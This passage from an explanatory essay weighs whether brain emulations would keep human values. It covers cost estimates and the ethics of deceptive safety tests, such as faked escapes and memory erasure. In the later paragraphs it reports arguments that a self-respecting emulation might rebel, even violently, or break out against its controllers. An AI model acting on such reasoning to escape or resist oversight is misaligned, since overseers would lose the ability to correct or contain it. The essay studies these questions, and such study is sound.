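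The participants in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* were more hopeful. One pointed out that human minds usually go wrong in familiar ways. This participant's view depended on whether researchers would get a "human-like" system or merely a "humanish" one, which behaves like a person but works differently inside. Researchers could check this by testing whether the emulation's responses have the same causes as those of a living brain. This is a fair answer to the memo for a very accurate emulation, but a project would need to run those tests before relying on it.

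The memo estimates that one emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 advanced AI chips, cost about $40,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a brain. At that speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's talk would give the emulations 20 years of experience rather than 4,000. That removes most of the benefit of building them, but it also makes the lack of evidence about their future values much less of a problem, because researchers have followed ordinary people's values for more than 20 years.

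The memo also predicts that emulations will arrive at least a year after AGI, too late to help build it, unless governments agree to halt AI development. If so, all three plans would be less useful, but this doesn't affect whether an emulation would keep the original person's values.

### What the testing does to the emulation

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) raises the problem of what safety testing would do to the emulation itself. Its example is Emma, whom a company called OpenMind builds in about 2080 by combining scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is therefore not a copy of any one person, but her tests are much like those a cautious project would want for Ana's emulation. OpenMind makes Emma believe that she has escaped and watches what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It also puts her through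 betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this could wrong Emma, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and the destruction of unwanted versions. They think there is a strong presumption against trying to align an emulation until someone has answered these objections, though they don't claim it could never be done ethically. They argue that giving Emma a great deal of pleasure afterwards would not cancel the wrong, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. Keeping backups might avoid destroying anyone, but it would leave more and more copies in the company's care.

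The treatment could also undermine the safety argument. OpenMind gives Emma a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values, because reflection might make her rebellious. If engineers did this to Ana's emulation, it could no longer meet the endorsement standard, which requires it to reflect. Arguments that depend on that standard, such as the one for turning an upload into a superintelligence, would lose their main premise.

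An emulation that kept its original's self-respect might refuse to tolerate such treatment. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that self-respecting persons should be ready to rebel, even violently, if others oppress them badly enough. The 2025 proposal likewise says that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to break out and take back its original's life. In these conditions, a more faithful copy of Ana would be more dangerous. Engineers could make the copy safer by making it more servile than she is, and it would then pass the one-sided condition by losing one of her values.

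Treating the emulation well would avoid this conflict but limit the evidence. Ana could agree before the scan to some deceptive tests, although it is doubtful that she can consent for a copy that may later object. If she allows 30 and the emulation passes them all, testers can say that its failure rate is below about 10%. To show a rate below about 0.1%, they would need it to pass 3,000, and an emulation that remembered that many deceptions would have little reason to believe anything the testers told it afterwards.
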